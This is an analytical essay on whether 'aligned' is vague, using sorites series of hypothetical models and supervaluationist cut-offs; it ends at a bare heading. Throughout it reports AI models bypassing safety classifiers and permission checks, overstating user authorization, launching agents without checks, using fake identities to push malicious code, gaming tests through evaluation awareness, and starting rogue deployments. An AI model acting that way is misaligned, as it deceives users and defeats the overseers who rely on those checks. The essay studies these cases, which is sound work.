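# Vagueness in the claim that an AI model is aligned

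## What vagueness is, and what people mean by "aligned"

Developers and researchers call an artificial intelligence (AI) model aligned when it behaves as the people who build it, use it or live alongside it want. Philosophers call a word vague when it has borderline cases and no apparent sharp boundary, as "tall", "bald" and "heap" do. If "aligned" is vague, some models are neither clearly aligned nor clearly not, and more testing won't change that. This matters because companies now release models, and legislators write legal duties, based partly on judgments about alignment.

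One example is Claude Mythos 5.1, a large language model that the AI company Anthropic released in September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of the model, describes rare cases in which it worked around safety classifiers (programs that block dangerous requests) or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. Very rarely, it launched other AI agents with their permission checks off. Fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (the model's outputs) contained any of this misbehaviour, which served the user's task rather than some separate goal. Two people could know all of this and still disagree about whether Mythos 5.1 is aligned. One might call it aligned because the rate is below one in 10,000. The other might disagree because the model bypassed permission checks at all, or because, at a million outputs a day, a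 rate just under that bound would mean close to a hundred such events daily.

The rate also depends on the setting. Anthropic gave a comparable figure for an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, in use inside the company. But in a hacking exercise set by the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) defines these as actions beyond the intended scope of the evaluation, and here they affected real people and organizations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. The two figures can't be compared directly, because one run contains many outputs. Still, anyone who calls Mythos 5 aligned because it "rarely" misbehaves has to say in which setting.

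### Borderline cases and the heap

A borderline case is one to which a word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, even when the relevant facts are known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* illustrates this last condition with a boy who may or may not be obese. People can't tell by looking at him, so his mother calculates his body mass index, and if that doesn't settle the question, she tries a weight-for-height chart. As long as some further method could settle it, the boy is a borderline case only relative to the methods she has tried so far. If no possible method could, he is an absolute borderline case, and the problem seems to lie in the concept of obesity rather than in her methods. In 1902 the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce described such cases in terms of speakers, whose habits of language leave it open whether the word applies.

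Words of this kind generate a famous paradox, the sorites, from the Greek *soros*, "heap". Historians usually credit it to Eubulides, a philosopher of the fourth century BC. In the version that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), it runs roughly like this:

1. A single grain of wheat is not a heap.
2. If 1 grain is not a heap, neither are 2 grains.
3. If 2 grains are not a heap, neither are 3 grains.
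4. And so on, one grain at a time, up to: if 999,999 grains are not a heap, neither are 1,000,000.
5. Therefore 1,000,000 grains are not a heap.

The first premise is uncontroversial. Each of the 999,999 conditional premises seems plausible because rejecting one means claiming that a single grain turned a non-heap into a heap. Someone who rejects the step from 4,711 grains to 4,712 would have to say what is special about that grain, when the two piles look alike and nobody learned the word "heap" by counting. Philosophers call this feature of a word tolerance, meaning that a small enough change never seems to affect whether the word applies. The logic also seems sound. It uses only modus ponens, the rule that takes one from "A" and "if A, then B" to "B", and a rule that is sound the first time should be sound the five-hundred-thousandth time. But the conclusion is false. The argument can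 also run in reverse, from a million grains down, to "prove" that one grain is a heap.

The obvious reply is to reject the general principle behind the conditionals, that adding one grain never makes a heap out of what wasn't one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an independent reason to reject such principles, which the logician George Boolos gave for a parallel argument about the word "child". The principle in that argument also implies ludicrous conditionals, such as that if a one-day-old human being is a child, so is a hundred-year-old. But in classical logic, if the principle about heaps is false, there is some number *n* such that *n* grains are not a heap and *n* + 1 grains are. That is a cut-off, an exact point at which the word starts or stops applying, and "heap" did not appear to have one.

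A sorites argument needs an ordered series, small steps between neighbours, and a word that clearly applies at one end and clearly fails at the other. Heaps that differ by one grain can form such a series, but so could AI models M0 to M1000, where Mk takes an unsanctioned action in k of 10,000 high-stakes test runs and the models are otherwise alike. Some philosophers define vagueness as the capacity to generate such arguments, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts this definition. If someone found the flaw in the argument, it might no longer seem sound, but "bald" would be as vague as before.

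### Ambiguity, generality, ignorance and disagreement

People use "vague" for several other complaints, and each calls for a different remedy.

An ambiguous word has two or more meanings. "Child" can mean someone's offspring, of any age, or a young person, and only the second meaning has borderline cases of age. A speaker can clear up the ambiguity by saying which meaning she intended, but that doesn't settle the borderline cases. If she announces that "child" means anyone under eighteen, she has introduced a new, exact meaning for a special purpose. In AI, "bias" is ambiguous. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) warn readers of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that a bias in a neural network is a number learned in training, and has nothing to do with bias as distorted judgement or output. Learning that a word has a second meaning gives nobody a reason to withdraw what they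 said, whereas someone who concedes that a ferry is a borderline case of "seaworthy", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, concedes that they don't know it is seaworthy.

A general word covers many different things, but its boundary can still be fairly exact. "Prime number" covers infinitely many numbers and has no borderline cases. In AI, "open-weight model" covers every model whose weights (the learned numbers that determine its outputs) the public can download, whether or not the model also counts as open source. Someone who calls a company's safety pledge vague often means only that it is too general to check. Adding detail can fix that and still leave every borderline case unresolved.

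Ignorance of the facts is probably the easiest to mistake for vagueness in discussions of alignment, because there is so much of it. Models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them. A writer on the LessWrong forum, cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that for Claude Mythos 5.2 the company linked such recognition to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of the transcripts from its automated audit, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, while giving little or no estimate of how far, or in which direction, this changes the model's behaviour. So nobody outside the company can say how the model acts when it does not suspect a test. That is a question about the model, and a better experiment might answer it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) likewise treats harm from known misalignment separately from the chance of severe misalignment that the company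 has failed to detect. Vagueness would remain even if somebody filled in all these blanks. (Some philosophers think vagueness is itself a kind of ignorance, but what they think people don't know is where the word's boundary lies.)

Finally, two people can know all the facts, use a word in the same way, and want different things. Some laboratory protocols in biology are useful for both harmless and dangerous experiments. A model might refuse every request for such a protocol. Its behaviour is not borderline, yet one person may think the protection is worth the loss to honest researchers and another may not. A sharper definition of "refuse" would not resolve their disagreement. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an agenda for safety research, calls human disagreement over how AI should behave a fundamentally unsolvable problem, and suggests using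 procedures such as voting to find acceptable ways to live with it. In this case, a vote could settle which policy the model follows.

### Three senses of "AI alignment"

"AI alignment" is ambiguous, even apart from its borderline cases. An early complaint about this, *The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023), compared the term to what political theorists call an empty signifier, which can rally many groups because it has no fixed meaning. The paper found that some earlier authors wanted AI aligned with people's standards, wants, motives, preferences, expectations or goals, while others meant avoiding suffering or far-future catastrophe. One study it reviewed asked human raters how much they agreed that a text was aligned with a human value such as morality. A rater might have given a low score because they understood the word differently, or because they understood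 it the same way but drew the line elsewhere, and the score alone doesn't show which.

Three years later, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still reports many definitions, not all of them compatible. It notes that much research settles for "ensuring that AI behaves as intended", because scientists don't know what coherent goals today's systems have, if any. The glossary by Bengio and colleagues defines alignment by human intentions, values or norms, which may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole.

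The most useful classification of what people mean by "aligned" is in *Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026). It starts from the observation that alignment is a relation between two things, so anyone who uses the word should say what has to be aligned and what it has to be aligned with. The paper identifies three pairs of answers in the research literature.

| Sense | What has to be aligned | With what |
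|---|---|---|
| Reliable task execution | Behaviour that testers can measure locally | The developer's intentions |
| Avoidance of social harm | Deployed systems in realistic settings | Some outside standard of what is good |
| Avoidance of takeover | What a future, highly capable system optimizes for | Targets that involve no takeover |

In the first sense, a system is aligned if it does what people want it to do, and misaligned to the extent that its outputs fall short of the most competent possible outputs in any respect. Strictly, a chatbot that invents a single citation is misaligned to that extent. In the second sense, a system is misaligned if its outputs, in the setting where people use it, create, perpetuate or worsen undesirable social trends. A recommendation system that maximizes clicks exactly as its designers asked, but leaves its users addicted or polarized, does well in the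 first sense but badly in the second. In the third sense, a system is misaligned if it optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world. The worry is that systems more capable than people would have an incentive to hide their objectives until humans could no longer interfere. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of alignment in this sense than in the first, because a system with hidden objectives would also have reason to behave well.

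Progress in one sense can be a setback in another. Training that reduces false statements makes a model more reliable and may limit the spread of misinformation, but researchers who fear takeover may object that it also makes the model more competent, and so better able to evade oversight if its objectives are bad. Jha and colleagues infer from such conflicts that no single ideal could unify the three senses. That seems too quick, since speed and safety conflict in car design and both still belong to one idea of a good car. Their two questions better support the claim of ambiguity, because measured behaviour, effects on a society and an optimization target are different objects, and a speaker can say which of them she means.

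The argument over Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, is an example. Anthropic wrote that the model "appears to be the best-aligned model" it had released, and added that it can sometimes take concerning actions. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risk of takeover, objected that the company had only trained away the surface signs of strategic thinking towards unwanted actions. *Claude Mythos*, the post by the blogger thezvi that quotes Soares, also includes the complaint that Anthropic could truthfully have claimed only new high scores on its alignment benchmarks. Both sides could accept all those scores. Once each side says whether "aligned" refers to behaviour in tests or to inner objectives, they no longer disagree about the word, but they still seriously disagree about what objectives, if any, the model has.

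The choice of a sense has to come first because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a word is vague only indirectly, by having a vague sense. So the question "is 'aligned' vague?" may have three different answers. Reliable task execution can be measured by failure rates, which can vary by tiny amounts. Harm to society also comes in amounts, but people also disagree about which trends are harmful. For takeover, one could argue that the line is sharp because a system either is or is not optimizing for it, although "optimizing for" may have borderline cases of its own. Someone who doesn't choose a sense can easily see a borderline case where there is none. For example, a model that passes all its behavioural tests, but whose objectives nobody has managed to examine, may look half aligned when it is clearly aligned in one sense and of unknown status in another. A rate of unsanctioned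 actions in test runs, as in the series from M0 to M1000, is most directly relevant to reliable task execution.

Regulators face the same choice. The European Union's AI Act refers to "alignment with human intent", but Jha and colleagues point out that its discussion of audits does not distinguish between the senses of alignment. An auditor who checks for demographic bias needs quite different methods from one who checks whether a model can copy itself without human help.

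### Verdicts, and three accounts of the cases in between

The standard tools for judging models include evaluations, evaluation thresholds and safety cases. An evaluation is a systematic assessment of a model's performance, capabilities, weaknesses or potential impacts, before or after release. An evaluation threshold is a level of measured behaviour, capability or risk at which a developer or regulator must act. For example, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but that it had not reached the company's next threshold, at which a model could replace rare experts. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A developer may base its decision to release a model on a safety case.

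Applying a threshold requires a yes-or-no answer, but a vague word doesn't always allow a clear one. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 paper that applied theories of vagueness to AI policy, traced unclear norms about what a system should do to vagueness in its specification. Philosophers have three main accounts of such cases. Supervaluationism holds that a statement is true only if it is true on every acceptable way of making its vague words exact, so a statement about a borderline case may be neither true nor false. *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy* (2026) counts this account among the best-known proposals. Epistemicism holds that every vague word has a sharp cut-off, but that nobody can know where it is. Degree theories hold that truth comes in degrees from 0 to 1, and that statements about borderline cases fall somewhere in between.

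## How "aligned" produces borderline cases

Whether a person is tall depends only on height, but AI models can fail in many ways. Borderline cases of "aligned" are easiest to find if we first assume that models can fail in only one way.

### One more run in ten thousand

In the series from M0 to M1000, model Mk takes an unsanctioned action in k of 10,000 high-stakes test runs, and nothing else differs: M60 is as capable as M400 and its lapses are just as serious. Suppose also that everyone knows k for every model. That sets aside sampling error, and the worry that a model behaves well only because it has recognized the test. The sorites argument then goes like this:

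1. M0 is aligned.
2. If M0 is aligned, so is M1.
3. If M1 is aligned, so is M2.
4. And so on, up to: if M999 is aligned, so is M1000.
5. Therefore M1000 is aligned.

As with the heap, the conclusion is plainly false, since M1000 oversteps its authority in one in ten high-stakes runs, yet no single step looks wrong. Someone who rejects the step from M60 to M61 has to explain why the sixty-first lapse stops the model from being aligned when the sixtieth didn't.

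Unlike a grain of wheat, an unsanctioned action may do harm. Over a million high-stakes runs, M61 would go wrong in about 100 more of them than M60, and one of those lapses might wipe out somebody's records. That is a good reason to prefer M60 but a weak reason to call M60 aligned and M61 not, because the same difference separates M12 from M13 and M700 from M701. If a difference of that size were enough to mark a boundary, the series would have a thousand boundaries. Anyone who still finds the difference too large can build a finer series, in which neighbours differ by one run in ten million.

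Comparisons within the series are exact. M60 is more aligned than M61, just as a person of 180 cm is taller than one of 179 cm, whether or not either is tall. Developers often make only such comparisons. Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5 roughly comparable to its earlier model Claude Opus 4.8 and slightly behind Mythos Preview, and wrote that it "shows more aligned behavior than models from other developers". These comparisons could all be true whether or not Mythos 5 is aligned.

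Suppose the acceptable cut-offs are the whole numbers from 11 to 200, and a model Mk counts as aligned when k is below the cut-off. On the strictest cut-off, 11, M10 is aligned and M11 is not. On the most lenient, 200, every model up to M199 is aligned.

| Models | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Status |
|---|---|---|
| M0 to M10, such as M5 | 0.1% or fewer | Clearly aligned: below every acceptable cut-off |
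| M11 to M199, such as M60 | 0.11% to 1.99% | Borderline: below some acceptable cut-offs but not others |
| M200 to M1000, such as M400 | 2% or more | Clearly not aligned: below no acceptable cut-off |

These numbers are stipulated. The way people use "aligned" doesn't favour 11 over 10 or 12 as the lowest acceptable cut-off, so the edge of the borderline region is probably vague too, which is called higher-order vagueness.

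The series also assumes an agreed way to count lapses. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found counting less simple after the hacking exercise in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs by seven models and lists 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. But AISI said these were not 19 separate incidents and came mainly from one sustained line of activity by a single agent. Mythos 5's record could therefore be counted as nine bad runs, 17 bad actions, or one long bad episode and a few smaller ones. Counting runs, as the series does, avoids that choice, but evaluators still have to decide whether an action was authorized, and "authorized" has borderline cases too.

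### Honesty, limits and harm

A model can be honest without being obedient, and vice versa. Suppose testers assign each bad run from two hypothetical models, P and Q, to exactly one category.

| Bad runs in 10,000 | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Misleads its user | 10 | 70 |
| Oversteps a limit | 90 | 15 |
| Causes harm by some other route | 20 | 20 |

Whether P or Q is more aligned depends on how their lapses are weighted. If every lapse counts equally, Q is more aligned, with 105 lapses to P's 120. If misleading a user counts twice as much as overstepping a limit, the weighted totals are 130 for P and 175 for Q, so P is more aligned. The two tie if misleading a user counts 1.25 times as much. The meaning of "aligned" doesn't determine whether the right weight is above or below 1.25.

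What philosophers call the small-improvement argument suggests that P and Q are not equally aligned either. Suppose the developer retrains P so that it oversteps a limit in 89 runs instead of 90. The new P is more aligned than the old one, so if the old P and Q were exactly equally aligned, the new P would also be more aligned than Q. But someone who couldn't choose between the old P and Q is unlikely to think that a difference of one run makes the new P more aligned than Q. So it seems wrong to say that P is more aligned overall than Q, less aligned, or exactly as aligned.

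Some philosophers hold that items like P and Q are incomparable, and others that "more aligned overall" is vague and that P and Q are a borderline case of it. On either view, a person could know every number in the table and still be unable to rank the two models. Ranking is easier in the series, where M60 at least has a definite place between M59 and M61.

A developer could set a minimum for each dimension instead of adding up the lapses. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue for something close to this in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*. They object that compressing several values into one training reward can let a high score on one dimension hide a critical violation on another. They picture acceptable behaviour as a region bounded by three thresholds, for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and they want some constraints, such as safety and privacy, to hold however useful the model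 is. A model's honesty could then not make up for serious harm. But three minimums need three cut-offs, and each can have its own sorites series. A model might comfortably meet the first two and be a borderline case on the third.

It's also unclear how many dimensions alignment has. Bao and colleagues ran a small trial with 91 synthetic prompts and four models, and judged that only 13.7% of the responses dealt properly with a conflict, a disagreement or missing information in the prompt. Some of the other responses looked cautious or factually precise but failed because, for instance, the model hadn't asked whether the user was authorized. Whether that is a failure of alignment or only of thoroughness depends on which dimensions count as part of alignment.

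METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, separates two of the dimensions in its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June. The report plots incidents in which AI agents misbehaved. The vertical axis is overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond the user's intended scope and boundaries, for example by circumventing safeguards or using resources it was not meant to have. The horizontal axis is deceptiveness, meaning the steps the agent took to avoid detection or conceal evidence. An agent that broke out of its test environment and openly reported doing so would be high on overreach and very low on deceptiveness, while the reverse would be true of one that faked a small result and then discouraged anybody from checking.

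More facts would help to place the points. Overreach depends on what the agent knew, which researchers may find out by examining its reasoning or its internal workings. But even when every point is placed correctly, someone who wants a single ranking still has to decide how much concealment is as bad as a given amount of overreach. The plot also can't show how often agents behave like this, because METR drew the incidents from developers' public reports, private disclosures and cheating on its own tests. METR did conclude that agents facing hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to complete the task or appear to.

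### What the model is for

M60 takes an unsanctioned action in 0.6% of high-stakes runs. Suppose one company uses it as a chatbot to draft letters, and an employee reads each letter before sending it. Another company uses M60 as an agent that can change the live systems its customers rely on. If the agent does 500 high-stakes tasks a day, it will take about three unsanctioned actions a day. The first company might reasonably call M60 aligned and the second might reasonably refuse to, even though they have the same model and the same test results.

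Delia Graff Fara built a theory of vagueness on this kind of dependence. *Shifting Sands* (Graff 2000, published under her earlier name) proposes that "John is tall" means that John is significantly taller than is typical. Whether a difference is significant depends on its size and on people's interests. Speakers also use norms other than the typical amount. An aunt can tell a nephew who has always been short for his age that he is "so tall" because he is significantly taller than she expected. By analogy, a model would be aligned if it does not go wrong significantly more often than some norm allows, given what the people concerned care about.

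The norm can also change with what people compare the model to. *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates*, by the linguists Kennedy and McNally, gives the example of the Mars Pathfinder mission, which was cheap for a space mission but very expensive for a thing called "Pathfinder", a class that includes mountain bikes. M60 might likewise be aligned for a language model but badly misaligned by the standards a bank sets for its staff.

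All this could be true of a word with no borderline cases. If the purpose of every use fixed an exact cut-off, "aligned" would be context-dependent and still precise. So it matters what happens once the purpose is settled. For the agent with production access, M0 is clearly good enough and M1000 clearly isn't, and the thousand small steps between them look as harmless as before. The acceptable cut-offs may all be lower than they are for the chatbot, but there will still be more than one. (The range from 11 to 200 should be read as belonging to a single purpose.)

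Occasionally a purpose gives a sharp boundary. In Graff's example, a man called Smith has some ground coffee. It's hard to believe that one grain could make the difference between enough and not enough if he wants a morning drink, but easy to believe if he wants to tip a finely calibrated balance with twenty quarters on the other pan. Similarly, a firm whose insurer cancels its cover at the sixty-first lapse in 10,000 runs has a reason to draw the line between M60 and M61. Most people who ask whether a model is aligned have purposes for which it's hard to believe that one lapse could make the difference.

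Graff also used interests to explain why each step of a sorites argument is so hard to deny. When someone spills a few grains while making coffee, the amounts before and after are the same for present purposes, because treating them differently would be more trouble than it's worth. If two things are the same for present purposes, one can't be significantly above the norm unless the other is. So when an evaluator compares M60 with M61 and sees no point in treating them differently, either both are aligned or neither is, and the conditional about them is true. Graff believed that there is still a boundary elsewhere in the series. If the evaluator looks for it, her attention makes a new pair the same for present purposes, and the boundary shifts. She can never move it out of the series, because nobody can actively consider a thousand pairs at once.

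Stanley (2003) criticizes this account in *Context, interest relativity and the sorites*. On the account, the content of a vague word stays the same along the series, but the truth of applying it changes with the time of evaluation. This has the awkward consequence that M60 could stop being aligned overnight, with no change to its weights, users or behaviour, because somebody began comparing it with a different neighbour. Graff accepted that a word like "tall" can come to apply to different people while their heights stay the same. This is easier to accept for "aligned", since alignment is a relation to what people want and should change when their wants do. It is much harder to accept that a model could stop being aligned because someone is thinking about a different pair of models. Graff's explanation of why the steps seem true is more convincing than her claim that attention moves the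 boundary, and someone can accept that standards depend on interests without accepting either.

### Could the word be sharp after all?

Some adjectives come in degrees and yet seem to have an exact standard. One road can be straighter than another, but strictly a road is straight only if it has no bends. Kennedy and McNally call such adjectives absolute. "Empty", one of their examples, requires only that a thing have no contents, whatever the context. "Tall" is relative, because its standard varies with context. In *Vagueness and linguistics*, van Rooij draws the same contrast with "tall" and "flat". If "aligned" is like "straight", it has no borderline cases in the series. It applies only to a model with no lapses, and people who apply it to M5 are speaking loosely, like someone who calls a theatre empty when six people are in it.

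The grammar of "aligned" lends this some support. The word comes from a verb, and Kennedy and McNally argue that such adjectives take their scale from the event the verb describes or from the thing the adjective applies to. A mechanic who aligns a car's wheels has finished when they are in the right position, so the scale has a top. Kennedy and McNally also treat the words that strengthen these adjectives as evidence about each adjective's scale and standard. In a corpus of about 100 million words of British English, they found "documented" with "well" 213 times and never with "very", and "surprised" with "very" 151 times and never with "well". People say "well-aligned", and Anthropic uses its superlative, "best-aligned", which suggests that "aligned" behaves like "documented". But people also say "very aligned", at least at work, so the evidence is mixed.

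Some definitions in AI research also fit the strict reading. If "aligned" means reliably executing tasks, any shortfall from the best possible output counts as misalignment. Only M0 could then be aligned, and even M0 would fail if its outputs had some other flaw. "Aligned" would have a sharp boundary, but no existing model would qualify.

Other definitions allow some failures. AISI (2026), for example, defines alignment as whether a model "reliably acts as intended, including respecting the limits it has been given". A reliable train can be late now and then, and "reliably" doesn't fix how many failures are too many. A person who calls a road straight will usually concede that it isn't strictly straight if a surveyor points out a slight bend. But a person who calls a friend honest usually won't take it back on hearing that the friend once lied about liking a present. She will reply that honest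 people do that sometimes. Told that M3 took an unsanctioned action in three runs out of 10,000, some people would withdraw the word "aligned" and others would say that it never meant flawless. "Aligned" seems to be closer to "honest" when it describes AI models, although it works like "straight" when it describes car wheels.

Even if the strict reading were correct, it wouldn't help much with decisions. People choosing between models ask which are aligned enough, since no model is perfect, and the sorites argument applies equally to "aligned enough". The strict boundary isn't entirely sharp either. Suppose a model has a clean record except for one run, in which it opened a file that its instructions neither mentioned nor ruled out. If opening the file is a borderline case of an unsanctioned action, the model is a borderline case of a perfectly aligned model.

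The case for a sharp line is stronger when "aligned" means avoiding takeover. Nobody would call a system aligned because it tries to seize power only occasionally, so a cut-off at zero is reasonable and the range from 11 to 200 would be absurd. But this kind of misalignment still comes in more than two grades. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic distinguishes pervasive from context-dependent severe misalignment. A defender of the sharp line can answer that one bad context is enough to make a system misaligned, which seems right for something as grave as takeover.

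Even with a cut-off of zero attempts, it isn't always clear what counts as an attempt. METR's central worry is a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission, and it grades these by size and by how hard they would be to find or shut down. It concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal one, but lacked the ability to hide a large one from an active investigation. Suppose an agent leaves a job running after its task ends, without telling anyone, because the job might be useful later. This is untidy if the job lasts a second, but it is an attempt to operate independently if the job lasts a year and the agent copies it to other machines whenever someone stops it. Between the two is a series of cases, each a second longer than the last, with no clear point at which the act becomes an attempt.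 METR also reported no known case, outside artificial scenarios, of an agent taking "egregious actions to gain long-term power", and both "egregious" and "long-term" have borderline cases.

### Where assessors divide

If "aligned" has borderline cases, careful assessors with the same evidence should sometimes disagree. Disagreement alone doesn't prove vagueness, since one assessor may have made a mistake, or the assessors may want different behavior from the model.

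The largest body of evidence comes from *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025). A model spec is a document in which a developer sets out how its models should behave. The researchers had AI models write requests in which two values conflict, such as doing the task as instructed and serving the interests of the business. In one, a user wants a paragraph telling a company's board that a move to cloud computing will definitely halve its costs, with no caveats. The researchers put about 300,000 of the more than 410,000 resulting scenarios to 12 leading models and scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how far it favoured each value. In more than 70,000 scenarios, the answers diverged widely across most of the models.

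They then had three AI models, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, check 5,000 answers by OpenAI's models against OpenAI's own specification. Claude flagged 48.1% of the answers as non-compliant or ambiguous, o3 flagged 35.5% and Gemini 36.5%. Pairs of judges agreed between 67.5% and 76.8% of the time, but judges who flagged answers at random at those rates would agree about half the time. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42.

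All three judges saw the same request, answer and specification, so most of these disputes weren't caused by a missing fact about the answer. In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum that leaves out evolution and climate change, and the model supplied one. o3 passed the answer because it contained no falsehoods, while Claude failed it because leaving out well-established theories sacrifices factual accuracy. In another case, a model explained how banks assess loans, and the judges disagreed about whether it needed a disclaimer. o3 counted the explanation as financial advice, while Claude counted it as education. The explanation looks like a borderline case of "advice".

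Other disputes arise when the specification's principles conflict, so that helping a user with a risky request breaks one and refusing breaks another. That conflict is a problem for whoever wrote the specification, and more exact wording wouldn't remove it. In the scenario nearest to M60, Claude 4 Sonnet could not decide whether an answer complied because it could not tell whether a disclaimer made the answer safe enough. Disclaimers vary in length and prominence, with no obvious point at which an answer becomes "safe enough".

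The study has limits as evidence about "aligned". Zhang and colleagues checked that most of the disagreements came from interpretation rather than oversight, but human judges might disagree in different ways. The scenarios were also deliberately hard, so judges with a kappa of 0.42 on requests built around conflicts of value could still agree almost perfectly on everyday ones, just as people who argue about M60 all agree about M5.

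The two assessments of Claude Mythos 5, published by AISI and Anthropic on 23 October 2026, concern a single model and a much more serious matter. In the worst case from the hacking exercise, the model tried to get malicious code into a real software project and deceived people in the attempt, though AISI found that no real-world harm resulted. The two bodies seem largely to agree about the behaviour. AISI describes it as a failure of alignment, and Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling it "a severe form of dishonesty". The behaviour was not borderline in that setting, since nine runs in 43 is about 2,100 in 10,000, twice the rate for M1000.

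In August, several missing facts could still have changed the verdict. AISI could not say how far the model believed it was in a fictional test. In a number of runs, a mistake in the task prompt had led the model to think, wrongly, that it couldn't succeed within the intended scope. Nobody had told it not to deceive people outside the exercise. By October, AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) had supplied part of the missing information in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, after re-creating the exercise in simulation. They found that the model often concluded that its targets were simulated, on grounds that didn't support the conclusion. It also frequently attacked in cases where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. These findings considerably weaken the excuse that the model made an honest mistake. The researchers advise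 evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

More facts could also settle the main point on which the assessments reportedly differ. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models tested, but they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because training had improved them or because they were more aware of being tested. A good enough experiment could identify the cause.

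No experiment of that kind could settle whether Mythos 5 as a whole is aligned, because the answer depends on how much weight to give a rare, extreme setting relative to an ordinary one. Someone who had read every transcript from AISI's exercise and from the model's everyday use inside Anthropic would still have to choose that weight.

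## The supervaluationist account, with many acceptable cut-offs

An evaluator can sometimes say whether a model is aligned without choosing a cut-off or a weight, because every acceptable choice gives the same answer. Wherever she sets the cut-off between 11 and 200, M5 is aligned and M400 isn't. Supervaluationists base their theory of truth on such cases.

The classic version comes from *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (Fine, 1975), which describes vagueness as a deficiency of meaning. Fine illustrates this with an invented word, "nice", which has two rules: every number above 15 is nice, and no number below 13 is. Neither rule covers 14. Studying 14 more closely would never reveal whether it is nice, but anyone could settle the matter by adding a rule. Supervaluationists see "aligned" in much the same way, although nobody ever wrote its rules down.

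### Truth on every acceptable cut-off

A precisification is a way of making a vague word exact. To be acceptable, it must classify the clear cases correctly, so a cut-off of 3 is unacceptable because it would count M5, which is clearly aligned, as not aligned. It must also respect connections between borderline cases. Someone who counted M60 as aligned and M50 as not aligned could classify every clear case correctly, but she would get the meaning of "aligned" wrong, because the two models differ only in that M50 misbehaves less often. The acceptable cut-offs in the series are the 190 from 11 to 200.

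A statement is supertrue if it is true on every acceptable precisification, superfalse if it is false on every one, and neither if it is true on some and false on others. Fine identified truth with supertruth, on the principle that "truth is secured if it does not turn upon what one means".

| Statement | Cut-offs on which it is true | Status |
|---|---|---|
| M5 is aligned | All | Supertrue |
| M400 is aligned | None | Superfalse |
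| M60 is aligned | 61 to 200 | Neither |
| M60 is aligned or M60 is not aligned | All | Supertrue |
| If M60 is aligned, so is M50 | All | Supertrue |
| If M50 is aligned, so is M60 | All except 51 to 60 | Neither |
| M60 is the last aligned model | Only 61 | Neither |
| Some model is the last aligned one | All | Supertrue |

Supervaluationists use "definitely" to talk about supertruth. "M60 is definitely aligned" is true if "M60 is aligned" is true on every acceptable cut-off, and otherwise false. M60 is a borderline case because it is neither definitely aligned nor definitely not aligned. Saying that M60 is not definitely aligned therefore doesn't imply that it is definitely not aligned.

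"M60 is aligned or M60 is not aligned" is true even though neither half is. The first half is true on the cut-offs from 61 up, and the second half is true on those from 60 down, so the whole statement is true on all of them. Fine compared this to ambiguity. Suppose John has gone to the river to fish. "John went to the bank" is true on one meaning of "bank" and false on the other, but "John went to the bank or he didn't" is true on both.

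One objection to comparing vagueness with ambiguity, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that an ambiguous sentence isn't true merely because it would have been true whichever meaning the speaker had chosen. Fine himself thought people grasp the options differently in the two cases. He likened ambiguity to several pictures laid on top of one another, and vagueness to a single unfinished picture with notes in the margin for completing it.

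Those notes include what Fine called penumbral connections, which are logical relations between borderline statements, such as "If M60 is aligned, so is M50". Fine used such connections to argue against simply adding a third truth value, "indefinite", for borderline statements. "M60 is aligned and M50 is not" and "M50 is aligned and M60 is not" each join two borderline statements. If the value of an "and" statement depended only on the values of its two halves, both would have the same value. But the first is false, and the second is true on the cut-offs from 51 to 60. Fine's own example was a blob that is borderline between pink and red and also borderline small. "The blob is pink and red" is false, but "the blob is pink and small" is indefinite.

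The method also works for models that fail in more than one way, such as the hypothetical models P and Q. Suppose it is acceptable to give misleading a user any weight from one to two times that of overstepping a limit. P and Q tie at a weight of 1.25, so P is more aligned on some acceptable weights but not on others, and "P is more aligned than Q" is neither true nor false. Retraining P so that it oversteps a limit in one fewer run makes it more aligned on every weight, but changes how it compares with Q only on weights between about 1.23 and 1.25. P can therefore definitely improve without definitely becoming more aligned than Q.

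### The last aligned model

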